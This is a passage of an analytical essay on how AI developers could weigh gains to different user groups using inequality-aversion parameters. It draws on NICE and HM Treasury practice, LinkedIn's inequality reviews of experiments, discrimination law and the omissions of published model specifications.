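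| US budget office, exponent 1.4 | Income | Estimates of the same kind | Withdrawn in 2025 |

None of the numbers officials adopted came from surveys of inequality aversion like those in England and the Netherlands. Officials preferred evidence about the value of money, which seems more factual, or continuity with earlier decisions, which protects the budget. They still relied on expert judgement at every stage, for instance in choosing 1.3 over 1.0.

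Each kind of justification has a weakness that would matter for AI. Past decisions may be unfair, and most developers have no published weights to be consistent with. Estimates of the value of money do not apply to most of what people ask a chatbot. Surveys address the right question, but NICE considered their results too unstable to use.

### Reporting the point at which a decision flips

Officials may not need to agree on a value of ε. In *A Threshold Inequality Aversion Parameter Approach to Interpret Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Results* (2026), Pandya, Zhu and colleagues propose that analysts calculate the value of ε at which two options have the same equally distributed equivalent (EDE), then compare this threshold with a range of plausible values. The more equal option is preferred if the threshold is below the whole range, and the option with the larger total is preferred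 if it is above. If the threshold is inside the range, the decision depends on how averse to inequality one is, and decision-makers have to look at other considerations.

Take policies P and Q again, where group A makes up 80 per cent of users. With the two groups' success rates filled in, the threshold is the ε that solves

0.8 × 80^(1−ε) + 0.2 × 40^(1−ε) = 0.8 × 76^(1−ε) + 0.2 × 50^(1−ε)

As before, the answer is about 0.85, where both policies have an EDE of 70.0. Out of 1,000 tasks spread evenly across users, group A completes 32 fewer under Q than under P, and group B completes 20 more. Q is therefore better if a success for group B is worth at least 1.6 successes for group A.

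Whether a threshold of 0.85 is low depends on which survey estimates it is compared with. Recent health surveys found medians from about 3.5 to 12, which would decide the choice in favour of Q. Surveys about income typically find 0.5 to 3, a range that includes 0.85. No survey has established a range for help from a chatbot. The threshold also changes with the measure of success. If every failed attempt earned half a point for partial success, P would score 90 and 70, Q would score 88 and 75, and the threshold would rise to about 2.3.

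Pandya and colleagues warn that, with three or more options, the one with the lowest threshold is not necessarily the best. Policy R, which gives the groups 66 and 64, overtakes P at an ε of about 2.3. At an ε of 3, R is therefore better than P, but Q is better still, with an EDE of 67.7 compared with 65.6 for R. Developers should therefore compare every pair of options or list which policy is best over each range of ε.

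The HM Treasury manual already requires something similar for other uncertain numbers. Analysts must calculate "switching values", which show how far an assumption would have to change before the preferred option stopped being good value.

### LinkedIn's inequality reviews

LinkedIn applied the Atkinson index to thousands of experiments on its own products over more than a year, as Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fairness Through Experimentation*. In each experiment, a random group of members got a new feature and another group kept the old version. Companies normally compare the two groups' averages. LinkedIn also compared their Atkinson indices, which equal 1 − EDE/average, for measures such as visits and job applications. A feature that raised the index made activity more unequal.

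To find a value of ε, the researchers asked people to imagine running a company that expects a million visits a week, 95 per cent of them from the more active half of its users. Engineers could reduce that share to 70 per cent, but total visits would fall. The smallest total a person would accept determines their ε. Someone who would accept as few as 900,000 visits has an ε of about 0.22, and someone who would accept 500,000 has one of about 0.95. This method measures the preferences of decision-makers, not of the public. The choice of ε is also limited because any value of 1 or more reduces the EDE to zero if even one member makes no visits.

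Every month, a team picked out the experiments that had most increased or reduced inequality and met the people who had run them. The team often encouraged those whose features had reduced inequality to do more of the same, and recommended that the others find out which members were falling behind. The effects on inequality were often unintended.

Instant Job Notifications, one of the successes, alerted job seekers within minutes of a suitable vacancy. It helped poorly connected members most, partly because they were less likely to hear about jobs from friends. LinkedIn scrambled the published effect sizes for confidentiality, so only their direction is informative. Faster pages and a version of the app for slow connections also reduced inequality. Promoting one feature did no harm to the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal. LinkedIn eventually cancelled it, though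 the paper does not establish that inequality was the reason.

Visits are a poor measure of benefit. Bundling notifications for the most active members reduced inequality, but the index would fall whenever those members visited less, even if nobody else gained. The EDE avoids this because it also accounts for the average. Tests on part of the membership can also mislead. If a feature helps moderately active members catch up with the most active but leaves out people who rarely visit, inequality falls within the test and may rise across the site, so Saint-Jacques and colleagues estimate both effects.

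LinkedIn used the index to review products rather than to train a model to maximise an equity-weighted score. An AI developer could copy these reviews more easily than it could change its training target. Because the index compares individuals, the reviews need no data on race or income, and they would flag a chatbot update that helped strong readers at the expense of weak ones even if nobody had thought to track reading skill.

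### Who has the authority to set weights

Ministers answer to Parliament for the Treasury's formula. NICE consults the public, discusses its methods at open board meetings and needs the health department's agreement before making changes that would raise costs. An AI company has no comparable mandate to decide that one user's gain should count twice as much as another's.

The company can reply that it already makes such decisions when it recruits annotators or counts everyone equally. This is a good argument for disclosing the weights, but it does not show that the company should choose them. The company could ask an outside panel that includes members of badly served groups to set ε or a range for it, and still do the technical work of measuring how much each group gains. If users knew the weights, those who disagreed could also switch to another chatbot.

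Official backing may not last either, as the American episode showed. A company that serves many countries would also face governments that want different weights. Publishing thresholds offers some protection, because the measured effects on each group stay the same when someone else chooses a different ε.

### Weights and discrimination law

Public bodies in Britain must have due regard to advancing equality for groups protected by the Equality Act 2010, and HM Treasury reminds analysts of this duty alongside its advice on distributional analysis. But the Act generally forbids a company from treating customers less favourably because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion, even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. It does permit better treatment of disabled people and proportionate "positive action". In the United States, federal law forbids racial discrimination in private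 contracts, including discrimination against white people. A weight that depended on a user's race would therefore be legally risky in both countries, though it is uncertain whether a weight inside a training objective treats anybody "less favourably".

Income, education and reading skill are not protected characteristics under the British Act, so weights based on them are safer. They still carry some risk because a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason. Weights based on language need particular care because language is closely linked to national origin. For speakers of African American English, a developer could base the weight on how badly the model handles prompts in that dialect, regardless of who writes them. Correcting the reward model's errors on the dialect would not require a weight.

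NICE's practice suggests another safeguard. NICE does not let its committees recommend a treatment only for certain social groups, because people with the same disease could then have different access to it. Reducing inequality can help a drug get approved, but every eligible patient can then have it. Developers could likewise use weights to choose between policies P and Q, then give everyone the chosen policy. No user would get a worse answer because of a label attached to them, though a claim of indirect discrimination would still be possible.

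### Costs to other users and false claims

Giving extra weight to some people's health can take more health from others than it adds. *NICE's new methods* cites estimates of the effects of NICE's old end-of-life rule between 2009 and 2011. Drugs approved under the rule gave cancer patients about 12,401 QALYs a year, while funding them deprived other patients of between 18,330 and 27,496. That loss would be justified only if a QALY for a dying patient were worth between 1.5 and 2.2 QALYs for someone else. The rule's maximum weight of 1.7 is high enough to justify the lower estimate of the loss but not the higher one.

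In a public dialogue that NICE ran on severe disease, very few participants had realised at the start that paying for a new drug displaces other care. Once they understood this, many took a more qualified view of giving severe disease extra weight, and they were surprised that NICE does not know which patients lose. An AI developer is better placed to find out who loses, because it can test the weighted and unweighted policies on every group before choosing one. It could also promise that no group would lose more than a set amount, such as five percentage points. Users who lose may still object that they pay the same subscription as everyone else. The best reply is that a single shared policy always suits some customers better than others, and that the unweighted policy also leaves some subscribers worse off than they could have been.

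Weights also give people a reason to misrepresent themselves. When NICE consulted its committee members, some feared that companies would "game" the system by submitting only favourable evidence. Companies still decide whether to submit distributional evidence, so the two submissions since 2025 are unlikely to be a random sample. If a chatbot used the weight to give better service to anyone who claimed to be poor, many people would claim it. If the weight only affects training, a single user gains almost nothing by lying, though an organised group of annotators might. The developer can reduce that risk by estimating gains from a panel whose members it has checked, for example by asking for proof that they receive a benefit, and by reporting results for every group it tested.

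### What published behaviour specifications leave out

Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, the best known being OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The editions of 2025 and early 2026 explain whose instructions take precedence in a conversation when the company, a business customer and a user want different things. Neither document specifies how much weight one group of users' gains should get relative to another's, or gives a rule for choosing between policies that suit different groups.

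Companies might fear that publishing a weight would only start arguments. NICE's published cut-offs did help critics attack its decision on Enhertu, but they also let NICE respond that 27 of its 32 decisions with a severity weight had been positive. A developer's entry for P and Q could be short, listing each group's success rate under both policies, the overall loss of 12 successful tasks per 1,000 from choosing Q, and the threshold of 0.85.
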